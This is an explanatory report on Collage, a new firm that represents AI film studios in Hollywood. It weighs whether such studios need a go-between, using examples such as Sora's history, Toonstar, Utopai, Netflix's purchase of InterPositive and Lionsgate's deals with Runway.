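# Collage and the representation of AI film studios in Hollywood

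## What Collage is and the business it enters

Collage is a management firm that represents AI studios, which make film, television or advertising mainly with generative AI. Dante DeSario, a former agent at United Talent Agency (UTA), one of Hollywood's largest, launched the firm with the media investor Michael Lambert in the week of 22 October 2026. They want to connect young AI studios with legacy studios such as Disney and Warner Bros., which finance and distribute films and series.

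Cheng (2026) reported Collage's launch in *Collage Wants to Navigate New AI Studios Through the Hollywood System*, for the trade publication TheWrap. DeSario told Cheng that he wants Collage to be a bridge from Hollywood's established companies to "new types of artists and companies", so clients could include individual artists as well as firms. Cheng wrote that studios were embracing AI more openly at the time, while a large part of the creative community still opposed it. A go-between would therefore need to persuade people as well as introduce them.

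Searches up to early December 2026 found no client names, fee terms, funding figure or staff count for Collage. They also found no company website and only one press account of the launch. DeSario and Lambert may have published some of this information somewhere the searches missed, and the firm may well have clients.

Lambert's background is uncertain for a different reason. Cheng calls him a veteran media investor, which fits a well-documented Michael Lambert. *Michael Lambert*, a profile on the organisation-chart website The Org, describes the president of Lambert Media Group, which invests in broadcasting, cinemas, technology and film production. He once ran domestic television at 20th Century Fox and worldwide distribution at HBO. He bought the Rave cinema chain with the investment firm TowerBrook Capital in 2009, and became an owner and board member of Village Roadshow Entertainment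 Group, which co-produced the *Matrix* trilogy with Warner Bros. A partner with that career would know most of the people an AI studio might want to meet. But the name is fairly common and no source found so far connects this Lambert to Collage, so the match is still a guess.

### The Sora calls of 2024

DeSario traces the firm to early 2024, when OpenAI previewed Sora, an AI model that generated video from text, images or existing footage. At first, OpenAI let only a small group use it. DeSario, then still at UTA, asked for access, but OpenAI turned him down. He knew that seven filmmakers were getting early access, and he got their information by making phone calls in which he pretended to be from OpenAI. According to Cheng, the resulting relationships became the foundation of Collage.

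Cheng treats the lie as what any eager agent would do. It is still slightly awkward for a go-between, since both sides of a deal have to take his word. The story also rests on DeSario's own account, and no version from OpenAI or any of the seven has turned up.

OpenAI did publish a list that fits. In OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), a post of 25 March that year, seven artists or groups gave their first impressions of the model:

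- shy kids, a three-person production company in Toronto, which used Sora for *Air Head*, a short film about a balloon man
- Paul Trillo, a director of experimental videos
- Nik Kleverov, co-founder of Native Foreign, a creative agency in Los Angeles
- August Kamp, a musician and multidisciplinary artist
- Josephine Miller, co-founder of Oraar Studio in London, which designs 3D visuals and digital fashion
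- Don Allen Stevenson III, an augmented-reality artist who began at DreamWorks Animation
- Alex Reben, a sculptor and OpenAI's artist in residence

VentureBeat's *OpenAI shows off first examples of third party creators using Sora* listed the same seven and called them a "select group of Sora invitees". The number matches DeSario's, so it is reasonable to infer that these are the people he reached, though "filmmakers" is a loose word for a list that includes a sculptor and a musician. Nobody needed a ruse to learn the names once OpenAI had put them on its website on 25 March, so DeSario presumably made his calls before then or wanted phone numbers rather than names.

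The post is also a fair record of how people in the trade used a video model at that stage, though OpenAI chose the testimonials for its own product. Few of the seven described making a film with Sora. Kleverov used it to sketch ideas for advertising clients, Stevenson used it to try out imaginary creatures before building them in 3D, and Reben used it as a starting point for sculptures. *Air Head* is the clear case of a finished story. However, at least three of the seven already worked through their own companies (shy kids, Native Foreign and Oraar), and Collage now wants to represent companies.

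### What became of Sora

Sora, the model that gave DeSario his start, is no longer on sale. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* (2026), OpenAI released the model to the public about ten months after the preview, when it already had many rivals, and its reception was mixed. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 in a dedicated app. *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, described it as more realistic and easier to control, with synchronized dialogue and sound effects.

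In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters, from Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars among others, so that Sora's users could make videos with them. Under the three-year agreement, Disney was also to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal ended about three months later because OpenAI had decided to close Sora, as Videomaker's *Disney exits $1 billion deal after OpenAI announces the end of Sora* (2026) reported.

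OpenAI announced the closure of Sora on 24 March 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora used a great deal of computing power at a time when every leading AI company was short of it, and OpenAI wanted its chips and staff for business products, where it faced pressure from Anthropic and Google. The decision had little to do with film. The research team stayed on to work on simulating the physical world for robots. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the day the app and website stopped, and 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. App users therefore had 33 days' notice, and firms that had built Sora into their production software had six months.

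Sora may return to film under other owners. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, the co-founder of DreamWorks Animation, was starting a company to train its own video models and win over filmmakers. The Information published *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* a month later. 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, gives details of the talks. Katzenberg's partners are Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. Their company would adapt Sora and sell software or services built on it, and OpenAI would take a share in the company. As of 13 October, the two sides were in talks but had not signed a deal or settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Neither side had commented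 publicly.

### AI studios and the companies that build the models

An AI studio uses video models to make films, series or advertisements, as shy kids did when it made a film with OpenAI's Sora. Its people write or acquire a story, decide how the characters and places should look, generate many short shots with one or more models, discard most of them, and then edit, voice and score the rest. A company that builds a video model, such as OpenAI, sells access to it, and its customers may be studios, advertising agencies or anyone with a subscription.

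The relation resembles that between a film company and a camera manufacturer, except that a camera keeps working after the manufacturer discontinues it. A video model normally runs on its maker's computers, so filmmakers lose access if the maker withdraws it. When OpenAI switched Sora off, people who had learned to work with it could keep their finished videos but could not make new shots. eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood’s Traditional Production Model* raises a broader worry that cheap production could free filmmakers from the old gatekeepers but make them dependent on a few owners of models and computing power. The article cites the producer and AI adviser Joanna Popper, who sees real promise for storytellers but fears that "five tech companies suck all of the financial gain out of the industry".

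"Mainly" is an important word in the definition. A legacy studio that uses AI to clean up a few shots remains a legacy studio. At the other border the line is less tidy, because some companies stand on both sides of it or have crossed it:

- Asteria is a studio that works closely with Moonvalley, a company that builds models. Together they developed a model named Marey, which, according to TechSpot, they trained only on licensed material, with payment to filmmakers and rights holders. An animator can feed in drawings and let the system handle the movement and the backgrounds.
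- Runway builds models, and Hollywood has taken them up widely. It was also the first such company to announce a collaboration with a film studio, but that did not make Runway a studio.
- Utopai Studios began, under the name Cybever, as a seller of tools for designing 3D worlds and turning rough previews of scenes into video. Creative Bloq's *An AI startup just became a film studio* describes the change: Utopai now makes its own films and series and presells them, which means that it sells the rights to show them before they are finished.

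Katzenberg's venture is hard to classify for the same reason. Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, presented Katzenberg's plan on 25 September as an animation studio, while The Information described a company that trains models and courts filmmakers. Either he intends to do both or the plan was still changing.

This difference determines what a firm like Collage can sell. Disney's agreement with OpenAI gave OpenAI the use of Disney characters and was to give it Disney's money as well, but it didn't include the sale of a film. An AI studio offers a legacy studio a project, or proposes to make one, which is closer to what Hollywood ordinarily buys and has an established way of buying.

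Collage is entering a business that is attracting more studios and more money. In May 2026, The Media Brain's *100 AI Studios Want To Re-Imagine "Old" Hollywood* described an explosion of start-up studios in and around Culver City, each hoping to become the next Pixar. In October, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* put Utopai among the private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. A company of that size can presumably get access to Hollywood by itself. If Cheng's description of DeSario's clients as "burgeoning" is accurate, they are more likely to be studios that can't.

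### From pitch to sale

Suppose five people at an AI studio have an idea for an animated series and a three-minute sample, but no contacts at any streaming service. Before signing a contract, they would usually meet four kinds of professional.

A manager tends to come first. Managers guide a client's career or business over years, and much of their work happens before there is anything to sell. The studio's manager might tell the founders that the sample looks good but the story stalls in the second episode, or that they should lead with this series and hold back the other two. The manager might also suggest advertising work to pay the rent in the meantime, and would introduce them to producers, an agent, and a writer with television credits.

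The agent finds the work and negotiates the price. A good agent knows which streaming service has just lost its animated hit, which executive there likes science fiction, and what that executive paid for the last series. The agent sends out the sample, schedules the meetings within a few days of each other so the companies feel some competition, and then negotiates the main terms: the fee, the number of episodes, and who keeps the rights to a sequel or to toys. The agent is paid a commission, which is a share of what the client earns. Managers are usually paid by commission as well.

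Getting an agent is difficult. For *You're a Filmmaker. How the Hell Do You Get an Agent?*, Gonzalez (2026) asked agents, managers, producers and a director how to do it. They said that the most reliable way is still to have a script people are already talking about, and that unsolicited emails are nearly useless because agents get dozens a week. Their advice was meant for writers and directors. An AI studio might have an advantage over a new writer because it can show video instead of only a script, but agents can just as easily leave a stranger's video unopened.

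The buyer is the studio, streamer or distributor that pays for the project. A development executive hears the pitch and, if it appeals, argues for it to the superiors who control the budget. They may turn it down, order the series outright, or take an option, paying a modest sum for the exclusive right to buy the project later. If the AI studio had brought a finished film, the buyer could acquire it. Once the buyer decides to go ahead, its business-affairs staff make the offer and negotiate with the agent.

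The entertainment lawyer comes last, though a careful client calls one earlier. The lawyer turns the page or so of terms that the agent and the buyer have agreed on into a contract. It covers what happens when things go wrong, such as who pays if the series runs late and when the rights return to the studio if the buyer never makes it, and it defines "profit". The lawyer also helps assemble the chain of title, the documents that prove who owns every element of the work. For an ordinary script, that can be a short stack of signed agreements, but the job is harder when a machine has generated the pictures.

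In real deals these jobs overlap. Managers join negotiations, lawyers make introductions, and an established company may send its own executives to the buyer without a representative. Collage is not the first firm to offer representation to people who make films with AI. In April 2025 the advertising director Davide Bianco and the producer Jeff Krelitz set up GRAiL, which proposed to make its own productions, do advertising work and represent AI filmmakers, according to an announcement on a blog, Gear Junction Tech's *AI-Driven Studio GRAiL Debuts* (2025). A firm that does all three can end up competing with its clients for the same commission. Cheng describes Collage as a management firm whose clients are studios, which is a simpler arrangement and puts it at the first of the four stages. DeSario's old job at UTA was at the second. In California an agent needs a licence, while a manager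 doesn't but may not procure employment for artists. An agent who becomes a manager therefore gives up, at least officially, the part of the work that ends in a sale.

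## The case for a manager who represents AI studios

DeSario calls Collage a bridge, so he must think that AI studios and legacy studios have trouble reaching each other without one. The full argument for that view goes roughly like this:

1. There are many AI studios, and most of them are tiny.
2. A buyer can't easily tell the good ones from the others.
3. The founders often come from technology or advertising, so they lack the relationships that would get them a hearing.
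4. Someone whom both sides trust can save both of them time, by checking the studios once on behalf of many buyers and by knowing which buyer wants what.

Most of the people who make parts of this argument, including DeSario, also sell the service. The Media Brain listed "the ability to partner with traditional Hollywood" among four things that the winning AI studios would combine, and its author's firm, Creative Media, represents AI companies and sells them legal and business advice. They may still be right, since people who work between two industries are well placed to notice a gap. But there is little evidence from people with nothing to sell, which would be more convincing.

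### How many AI studios there are

The usual count is nearly 100 AI studios since 2022. It comes from FBRC.ai, a consulting firm that works with studios, technology companies and start-ups. According to its newsletter post, *FBRC.ai's first AI Industry Report Goes Live!* (2025), the firm put out a public call on LinkedIn, and 98 companies that considered themselves AI studios took part. FBRC.ai also interviewed nine companies at length, which Deadline (2025) described as seven studios and two start-ups that make tools for them. Deadline's list included Asteria and shy kids, the Toronto company that had early access to Sora.

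The 98 studios volunteered to be counted, so the figure leaves out those that never saw the post or chose not to answer, and it includes any company that called itself an AI studio. The true number in early 2025 could have been well above 98. The figure is also dated. The Media Brain repeated it in May 2026, more than a year after the survey, and FBRC.ai's review of the year, *Goodbye 2025, Hello 2026*, still cited the survey. For its next report the firm turned to individual creators, as it announced in *Attention AI Creators!*, and no newer count of studios has turned up. New companies have appeared since, and some of the original 98 have presumably closed. Post Magazine's *Overture Studios combines AI with traditional production techniques* (2026) reported one launch in February.

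The case for a manager depends more on the size of these companies than on their exact number. According to Deadline, more than 60% of them had between one and five employees. If the founder of a five-person company spends a month seeking meetings, a fifth of the workforce isn't making the film. This seems to be the strongest argument for a manager, and it applies even to founders who are good at meetings.

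A buyer who relies on Collage gets a shortlist of studios, and the value of that list depends on how well DeSario chooses. It is easy to exaggerate how many meetings this saves. If 98 studios each wanted to meet ten buyers, that would take 980 first meetings. A go-between who knew them all would need only 108 introductions, 98 to studios and ten to buyers. But a manager who guides careers can't look after 98 companies. If Collage took on ten, a buyer who relied on it would see only those ten, and the other 88 would keep sending emails.

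### What a buyer cannot see in a sample

FBRC.ai asked founders what protected their businesses from competitors. According to a passage of the report quoted by The Media Brain, nearly every founder answered that "the most substantial moat is not technical" but the ability to craft a good story. Rachel Joy Victor, who wrote the report, welcomed this turn to narrative as a relief from the previous two years of hype. Deadline quoted her as saying that technology companies, not the studios they hoped to sell to, had led the talk of making a whole film at the press of a button.

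The founders' answer makes sense, because most studios can subscribe to the same video models as their rivals. But founders who hope to sell to Hollywood also have good reason to praise storytelling, and none of them had to demonstrate that they were good at it. If "nearly every founder" refers to the people FBRC.ai interviewed, it covers nine companies at most.

Taken at face value, the finding weakens the claim that buyers need help. Development executives judge stories for a living, so they can read an AI studio's script as they would any other and watch its short film without a guide. AI footage is also no longer much of a novelty to them. *Deepfakes, AI Shorts and YouTube OGs* (Cobb, Patton and Seitz, 2026) reports that one of the main points at an event TheWrap held in September 2026 was that filmmakers already use AI in their pitches to Hollywood executives.

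A better argument for vetting is that a sample leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know. An AI studio can generate hundreds of shots and show only the best forty. A buyer who sees three good minutes learns fairly little about whether the same team can keep a character's face consistent for ninety, take an executive's notes without starting again, or finish on time. The sample also doesn't show whether the company will still exist by then. In its review of 2025, FBRC.ai expected some start-ups to merge or restructure. The Media Brain predicted that most of the 100 studios would fail, while three or four would matter a great deal.

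A manager who has worked with a team for two years would know some of these things, such as whether it delivered its last job on time and whether the person who made the impressive shots still works there. This helps a buyer who is about to order eight episodes from a five-person team.

But a manager normally earns money when a client sells something, which gives him a reason to recommend all of his clients. The main check on him is that he wants the same executive to take his call next year. An executive needs a few deals to learn whether a manager's recommendations are any good, and Collage, which is about six weeks old, has not announced any. Executives may well trust DeSario's recommendations from his time at UTA, but he would have built that trust by answering different questions about more conventional clients.

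Hearing from the buyers would help, but so far no studio or streamer seems to have complained publicly that it can't sort AI studios, or asked for someone to do it.

### Where the founders come from

The claim that founders lack relationships is the weakest of the four, at least for the best-known studios. Several have founders or backers who don't need an introduction to a film executive. Jon Erwin, who made the television series *House of David*, founded Innovative Dreams, which came out of stealth in April 2026. Doug Liman, who directed *The Bourne Identity*, backs Acme AI & FX. The founders of Asteria include the actor and director Natasha Lyonne, and The Media Brain also lists Paul Trillo, another of the seven early users of Sora, as a founder.

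There are founders who fit the description better. Davide Bianco of GRAiL came from advertising, and so did PJ Accetturo of Genre AI.

Reporters write about the studios with famous founders. The Media Brain explicitly chose the companies most worth watching for its list, so the list can't show what the typical founder is like. The studios most likely to need a manager are among the 60% with five employees or fewer, and there is no survey of where their founders used to work. The claim could easily be true of most AI studios but false of nearly all the ones that will get a film made.

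### Promise and Genre AI as types of client

Promise and Genre AI, two of the better-documented AI studios, show that such companies might want different things from a manager. Neither is connected with Collage.

Promise, based in the Los Angeles area, launched in November 2024. Its chief executive, George Strompolos, founded the online video company Fullscreen, and its president, Jamie Byrne, led YouTube's partnerships with creators. The third founder, Dave Clark, is an independent filmmaker who works with generative AI. In its launch statement, Promise stressed Strompolos and Byrne's part in building YouTube and the early business of online creators. The production company North Road and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested at the start. TheWrap's *Promise AI Studio Adds Google, Michael Ovitz as Investors* reported that Google and Ovitz, the co-founder of the agency CAA,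 invested in 2025. At that point, Promise planned to start production on its first feature film later that year.

Promise builds its own production software, Muse, and has hired people with long film careers, including Rob Nederhorst, a visual effects supervisor whose credits include *John Wick 3*, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Promise Bolsters Executive Team with Senior Entertainment and Technology Leaders*, a copy of the company's press release. Clark also has a lawyer. The law firm Weintraub's *George Strompolos, Jamie Byrne, and Dave Clark Launch Gen AI-Focused Studio, Promise* (2024) announced the launch as its client's news. With Ovitz among its investors, Promise can get a meeting anywhere in Hollywood, and it is hard to see what it would pay DeSario for.

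Genre AI is more plausible as a type. Accetturo runs it with Tawny Toci, who has a Silicon Valley background, and it is best known for viral ads for companies such as Oracle and the prediction market Kalshi. Advertising Week's *PJ Accetturo* (2025) credits him with more than 15 years in television and advertising and his company with over 200 million views. He also has some experience in entertainment, having written and produced *Ghosts of Ruin*, with Rosario Dawson and Justin Long.

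In an interview with Wrapbook, Accetturo argued that brands can do themselves serious harm by skimping on AI advertising. He had in mind AI commercials for McDonald's and Coca-Cola that annoyed part of the public, and he thought there was room for a premium agency that worked only with AI. His argument is also a sales pitch, but such an agency could charge a good price for service work.

According to The Media Brain, major studios now go to Genre AI to bring their stories and characters to life. If so, Genre AI needs help choosing among these jobs more than it needs introductions. A studio that works on other people's characters earns a fee but keeps no rights. A manager might push it to spend part of the year on a story of its own, and to keep some of the rights when it sells that story. In *Goodbye 2025, Hello 2026*, FBRC.ai observed that many early "products" in the field still work more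 like services, which suggests that the problem is common. This is probably a better argument for a manager than helping buyers find studios, because it applies to studios that buyers have already found.

### Who already represents AI studios and filmmakers

The closest precedent is Toonstar, an animation studio that uses AI to cut the time and cost of production. Animation Magazine's *WME Signs AI Animation Studio Toonstar & Sets Creator Project* reported that Toonstar signed with the agency WME for exclusive representation and called itself one of the first AI animation studios to sign with a major talent agency. Luisa Huang, its co-founder, said the partnership "validates our approach and will help us scale original animated IP". Both companies had an interest in making the deal sound important, but Huang was at least speaking as a founder whose studio is the agency's client.

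WME also planned a slate of animated series with Toonstar and online creators. The first is with the comedian Nigel Ng, a WME client whose character Uncle Roger has over 10 million YouTube subscribers. The series gives Toonstar a star and lets Ng, who says he can't draw at all, make a cartoon. An agency can make this kind of match because it represents performers, but a new management firm for AI studios mostly can't.

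Still, Toonstar is an odd example of a studio that needed help reaching buyers, who could have found it without WME. Its founders, John Attanasio and Huang, were executives at Disney and Warner Bros. It already had well-known investors, including Founders Fund and Snap, and an earlier series, *StEvEn & Parker*, with billions of views on YouTube. The announcement did not name a network or streamer for the Uncle Roger series, and no later news of a sale or release has turned up.

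GRAiL looks more like Collage. It launched in April 2025 with ten AI filmmakers, Gear Junction Tech reported, including Bianco, who had co-directed an AI-made Christmas commercial for Coca-Cola. Some of the others worked under names such as PhantomX and Kavan the Kid. They were individual directors who had made short films, whereas Collage wants companies. GRAiL also signed up two film producers as advisers, Adrian Askarieh, who produced *Hitman*, and Bob Teitel, who produced *Bob Marley: One Love*. The founders evidently thought that people from advertising and comics needed some Hollywood names beside them, which supports DeSario's case a little.

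It is hard to tell whether this worked. GRAiL was preparing an animated series from *Life House*, a graphic novel based on Pete Townshend's unfinished rock opera, and it had its own production system, Delray. In the year and a half since, no report has turned up of GRAiL selling a film or series for a client. Small firms don't announce everything, so this is only weak evidence of failure.

Other precedents are weaker. CAA signed Soul Machines, a maker of AI avatars, in 2020. Its co-founder Mark Sagar had won two Oscars for his work on capturing facial movement (Tubefilter, 2020), so this client also had Hollywood connections. Neither UTA nor CAA is known to have signed an AI studio or AI filmmaker in 2025 or 2026. In autumn 2025, several agents were reportedly interested in Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from the British company Particle6. Her creator, Eline Van der Velden, promised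 news about representation "in the coming months" (Fortune, 2025). Actors were furious, and no agency seems to have announced a deal.

The anger over Norwood suggests that a specialist firm might have an advantage over the big agencies, which earn their money from actors, writers and directors, many of whom loathe generative AI. IQ Magazine's *Talent agencies hit out at OpenAI's Sora 2* reported that WME withdrew all of its clients from Sora 2 when OpenAI released it, and that CAA and UTA criticised the product. UTA, DeSario's former employer, said in a statement quoted by MPR News (2025), "There is no substitute for human talent in our business". An agent there who wants to sign an AI studio would have to justify it to colleagues, whereas DeSario, as far as anyone knows, represents no actors who might object.

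This conflict is limited, because the agencies objected to the use of their clients' work and faces without consent or pay, and an AI studio that gets consent doesn't do that. WME was therefore consistent when it signed Toonstar and kept its clients out of Sora 2. The agencies also have their own AI partners. WME works with Vermillio and Loti to protect its clients' images and voices, and the agency Verve has a partnership with Incantor AI, which intends to track the rights to what people make on its platform, as The Ankler reported. These deals mostly serve the agencies' existing clients, so they leave room for a manager who puts AI studios first. That room would shrink quickly if AI studios started to bring in large commissions.

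### The comparison with online creators

People who favour representing AI studios often have YouTube in mind. Chris Jacquemin, WME's head of digital strategy, compared AI to YouTube's early days in a 2025 interview with Low, *WME’s Top Digital Exec*. The comparison is attractive to an agent because amateurs with cheap tools made videos outside the system, and Hollywood, which took some time to see their value, now competes for them. Cobb (2026) reported in October, in *The Screen Gems YouTuber Pivot Is Further Proof That Creators Are Hollywood's Future*, that Sony's Screen Gems had turned to films led by creators and hired a YouTube executive, Fede Goldenberg. A month later Jarvey (2026), in *The Little Guys Taking on CAA and WME as Agency Creator Wars Erupt*, described smaller agencies competing with CAA and WME to represent creators.

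Intermediaries played a part in this, and some did what Collage proposes to do. Digiday's *Joint signings highlight growing convergence between creator and Hollywood agencies* describes how Reign Maker Group, which represents creators, and the Hollywood agency Paradigm jointly signed three clients. One was Max Goodrich, who makes scripted videos and wants to move into film and television. "I needed representation that understood both sides of that," he said.

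Jonathan Chanti, the head of Reign Maker, said the firm might turn down advertising work that would hurt a client's standing with people in film, and might steer the client toward videos that are less viral but show more talent. Chanti has an interest in promoting the service he sells, but his advice is specific and could apply to an AI studio almost unchanged. Genre AI, which makes viral commercials, would face much the same choice.

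The comparison fails when it comes to audience. Goodrich came to his representatives with nearly half a million subscribers on YouTube and TikTok, and Ng came to Toonstar with 10 million. An executive who has never heard of either man can look up these numbers and expect at least some of those people to watch the creator's next project, so the executive can do much of the vetting before a manager makes a pitch. An audience also brings in advertising money, so a representative can earn commission before the film career begins.

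Most AI studios have nothing like this. They may have a short film that did well on social media for a week, or many views on work that belongs to somebody else. Genre AI has 200 million views, but the people who laughed at a Kalshi commercial didn't subscribe to Genre AI, and few of them could name it. Viewers follow a person or a character, so Toonstar borrowed audiences from creators like Ng. Other AI studios could do the same, though a creator with 10 million subscribers can be choosy about partners.

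A studio without an audience needs a go-between more than Goodrich did, because it has so little else to recommend it to a buyer. The go-between's job is also harder, since DeSario would have to ask an executive to trust his taste, while Goodrich's manager could cite audience figures.

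## The case that studios and AI companies can deal directly

Collage would have less to offer if legacy studios could get AI expertise without AI studios, or if AI studios could find money and viewers without legacy studios. There are recent examples of both. Netflix has bought an AI company, Amazon has set up its own AI unit, and A24 and Lionsgate have made agreements with companies that build models. Among AI studios, Utopai Studios has presold its own films and series.

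### Studios that build, buy or find a partner

Executives who favour direct deals tend to argue that engineers and filmmakers should work side by side, which would leave no obvious place for a middleman. When Google announced its partnership with A24, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the best way to develop tools for artists was "to work directly with them", TheWrap reported.

Netflix chose to own the tools by buying InterPositive in March 2026, four years after the actor and director Ben Affleck started the company. InterPositive had about a dozen employees, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026), and Netflix did not disclose the price. The whole team moved to Netflix, with Affleck as a senior adviser.

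In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck said his team filmed its own training footage on a soundstage and used it to make fairly small models that learned filmmaking techniques rather than actors' performances. According to TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*, InterPositive trains a model for each new production on the dailies, the raw footage from each day's shoot. Editors can then use the model to replace a missing shot, correct the lighting or improve a background.

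InterPositive is therefore useful only once somebody has shot a film. Netflix acquired software and the people who can develop it, but it still has to find stories and directors elsewhere. InterPositive isn't an AI studio in the sense that Promise or Genre AI is, so the purchase is little evidence of whether Netflix would buy a series from one. Affleck also hardly needed an introduction to Netflix. Seven weeks before the sale, he was photographed with its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, at the premiere of the Netflix film *The Rip*.

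Amazon MGM Studios built its own unit, AI Studios, under Albert Cheng (not the Cheng who reported Collage's launch). Albert Cheng works with Raf Soltanovich, who oversees technology for the studio and for Prime Video. In March 2026, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*, Amazon was using AI to map out scenes before filming and to help with effects afterwards. Cheng said a crew could shoot something and see nearly finished images the same day. He also promised Amazon would always use human writers, actors and directors, partly because it wants copyright in the result.

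Amazon built the unit itself, so there was no deal for a representative to negotiate. But an in-house unit can still buy from outside studios. Albert Cheng said Amazon could fit "five movies" into what it would normally spend on one, and was putting the savings into more content. If Amazon does make many more films, it will need more stories and more people to make them, and some could come from AI studios. Cheng also expects AI to let more individuals "be their own content studio", which would give DeSario more potential clients.

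Prominent independent producers can also start their own AI studios instead of hiring outside ones. eWeek reported that Imagine Entertainment, Ron Howard and Brian Grazer's company, has launched an AI studio called Obsidian and is working on *The Code*, an animated film that Howard is directing.

A24's agreement is different because the technology company paid the film company. In June 2026 Google announced a research partnership in which DeepMind and A24's filmmakers would develop new techniques over several projects. Google also said it had invested in A24 but did not give the amount. TheWrap put it at about $75 million and described it as Google's first stake in a film studio.

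In return for its advice, A24 gets access to DeepMind's research and computing infrastructure and a say in what DeepMind builds, according to unnamed sources cited in *Google strikes AI partnership with A24* (Kay, 2026). The agreement runs for several years and lets A24 use other companies' tools. Google gets no access to A24's library, so it can't train models on A24's films, according to The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24 as DeepMind launches AI filmmaking research*. One of the first projects uses AI to draw storyboards, the rough sketches directors use to plan shots.

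When fans objected to A24's AI collaboration with Google, A24 spokeswoman Sophia Shin replied, "This is a research partnership", according to *A24 Knows You’re Mad About the Google AI Collab*. That description seems fair, since A24 has not agreed to buy an AI-made film from Google. An AI studio with a film to sell could still approach A24.

### Lionsgate and Runway since 2024

Lionsgate's dealings with Runway go back the furthest, and they show some of the trouble a studio can get into when it has little experience with the technology. In September 2024 the two companies agreed that Runway would train a model on Lionsgate's library, which includes the *Twilight*, *John Wick* and *Hunger Games* films. Lionsgate's filmmakers would use the model on new productions, as Meyer (2024) reported in *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*. No other company would have access to it.

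A year later the plan was in trouble. TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate's Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* cites two people familiar with the plan who said the library was too small for the films Lionsgate had in mind. One of them thought even Disney's would be too small. Lionsgate's library has more than 20,000 titles, but a video model has to learn how muscles move, how light falls and how objects behave in any scene a director might ask for, and one company's films cover only part of that.

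The law was also unclear on whether Lionsgate needed actors' consent to train a model. Lionsgate owns its films, but actors may have a separate claim over the use of their faces. Lionsgate had also put its library into a single model while filmmakers were finding that they needed several, because one might be good at faces and another at crowds.

Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, had boasted a month earlier that he could have AI turn an action franchise into an anime film: "Three hours later, I'll have the movie." Lionsgate told TheWrap that its AI work was going ahead as planned and that its agreement with Runway had never been exclusive.

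An adviser who had worked with several video models might have warned Lionsgate about some of this, but a legacy studio can hire a consultant for that. A manager who earns commission when AI studios sell their work would have a reason to be pessimistic about a deal that left those studios out.

The two companies tried again in June 2026. Runway (2026) announced that Lionsgate had taken a stake in it and that they would develop new projects together, beginning with a series of short episodes that draws on stories Lionsgate already owns. The stake wasn't a cash transaction, according to FutureParty's *Lionsgate Takes Stake In Runway AI*, which cited Variety. TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* noted that the companies did not name the franchises or give a release date.

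This second agreement is worse news for Collage than the first, because Lionsgate gave work that an AI studio could do to the company that builds the model. Making short series from a legacy studio's characters is close to what Genre AI reportedly already does for major studios.

Lionsgate may also have had its shareholders in mind. In August the activist investor Anson Funds complained that Lionsgate's shares fell whenever a new AI video model came out, and it wanted the company to prove the market wrong or sell itself (Dina, 2026, *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser*). A studio under that pressure can point to a partnership with Runway, while a contract with five people unknown to investors would probably do less for the share price, even if they made a better series.

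### Who arranged these deals

It isn't publicly known who made the first approach between Netflix and InterPositive, Google and A24, or Lionsgate and Runway. No agent, manager or banker appears in the accounts of these deals found so far, but companies often leave advisers out of their announcements, so an intermediary may well have acted for Affleck or A24. *New Funding to Scale World Simulation* (2026), Runway co-founder Cristóbal Valenzuela's announcement of the company's February 2026 funding round, listed the investors but named no lawyers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) announced separately that it had advised Runway.

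The better evidence for direct dealing is that these companies already employ people to do part of the job DeSario wants to do for the industry. Lionsgate has a chief AI officer, Kathleen Grace, and an AI steering committee. Amazon has Albert Cheng. Scott Belsky, a former chief product officer of Adobe, leads A24's technology arm, A24 Labs, and presumably knows the technology industry better than most Hollywood managers do.

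On the other hand, these executives are the people a manager would want to call. Someone selling an AI-made series once had to guess which executive would take it seriously, but at Lionsgate the obvious person now has "AI" in her title. Lionsgate also owns a management firm, 3 Arts Entertainment, which could sign some AI filmmakers if Lionsgate wanted closer ties with them, though a potential buyer of their work would then own the firm representing them.

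### AI studios that sell their own work

The other way to remove a go-between is for the AI studio to bypass the legacy studio. Supporters of this approach think filmmakers won't need a huge company to fund them once their films no longer require huge budgets. They can raise money from investors and distributors, or sell directly to viewers, and keep more of the rights.

Utopai is the most developed example. Its first film, *Cortés*, is about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. Nicholas Kazan, an Oscar-nominated screenwriter, had been trying to get it made for more than 30 years. *Project Space* is an eight-episode science fiction series, and its director, Martin Weisz, says a conventional production would have needed a much larger investment. Cecilia Shen, Utopai's co-founder, told Creative Bloq that she wants to find out what filmmaking can become when the technology is part of it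 "from the start".

In an ordinary presale, a distributor in one country promises to pay a fixed sum when the producer delivers the film. The producer can take several such promises to a bank and borrow against them to pay for the production. This lets a company make a film without a legacy studio, but the distributors and the bank have to believe that it will finish the film. Kazan's name and Weisz's experience presumably help convince them. A five-person studio with a good three-minute sample would have a much harder time convincing them.

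Utopai gave worldwide sales to K5 International, an outside company whose people have experience with conventional films. A sales company like this finds distributors, negotiates with them and usually keeps a percentage, so Utopai avoided the legacy studio but still used a go-between. This seems a better precedent for Collage than for the view that AI studios can manage alone, although Utopai chose a film sales specialist rather than a manager.

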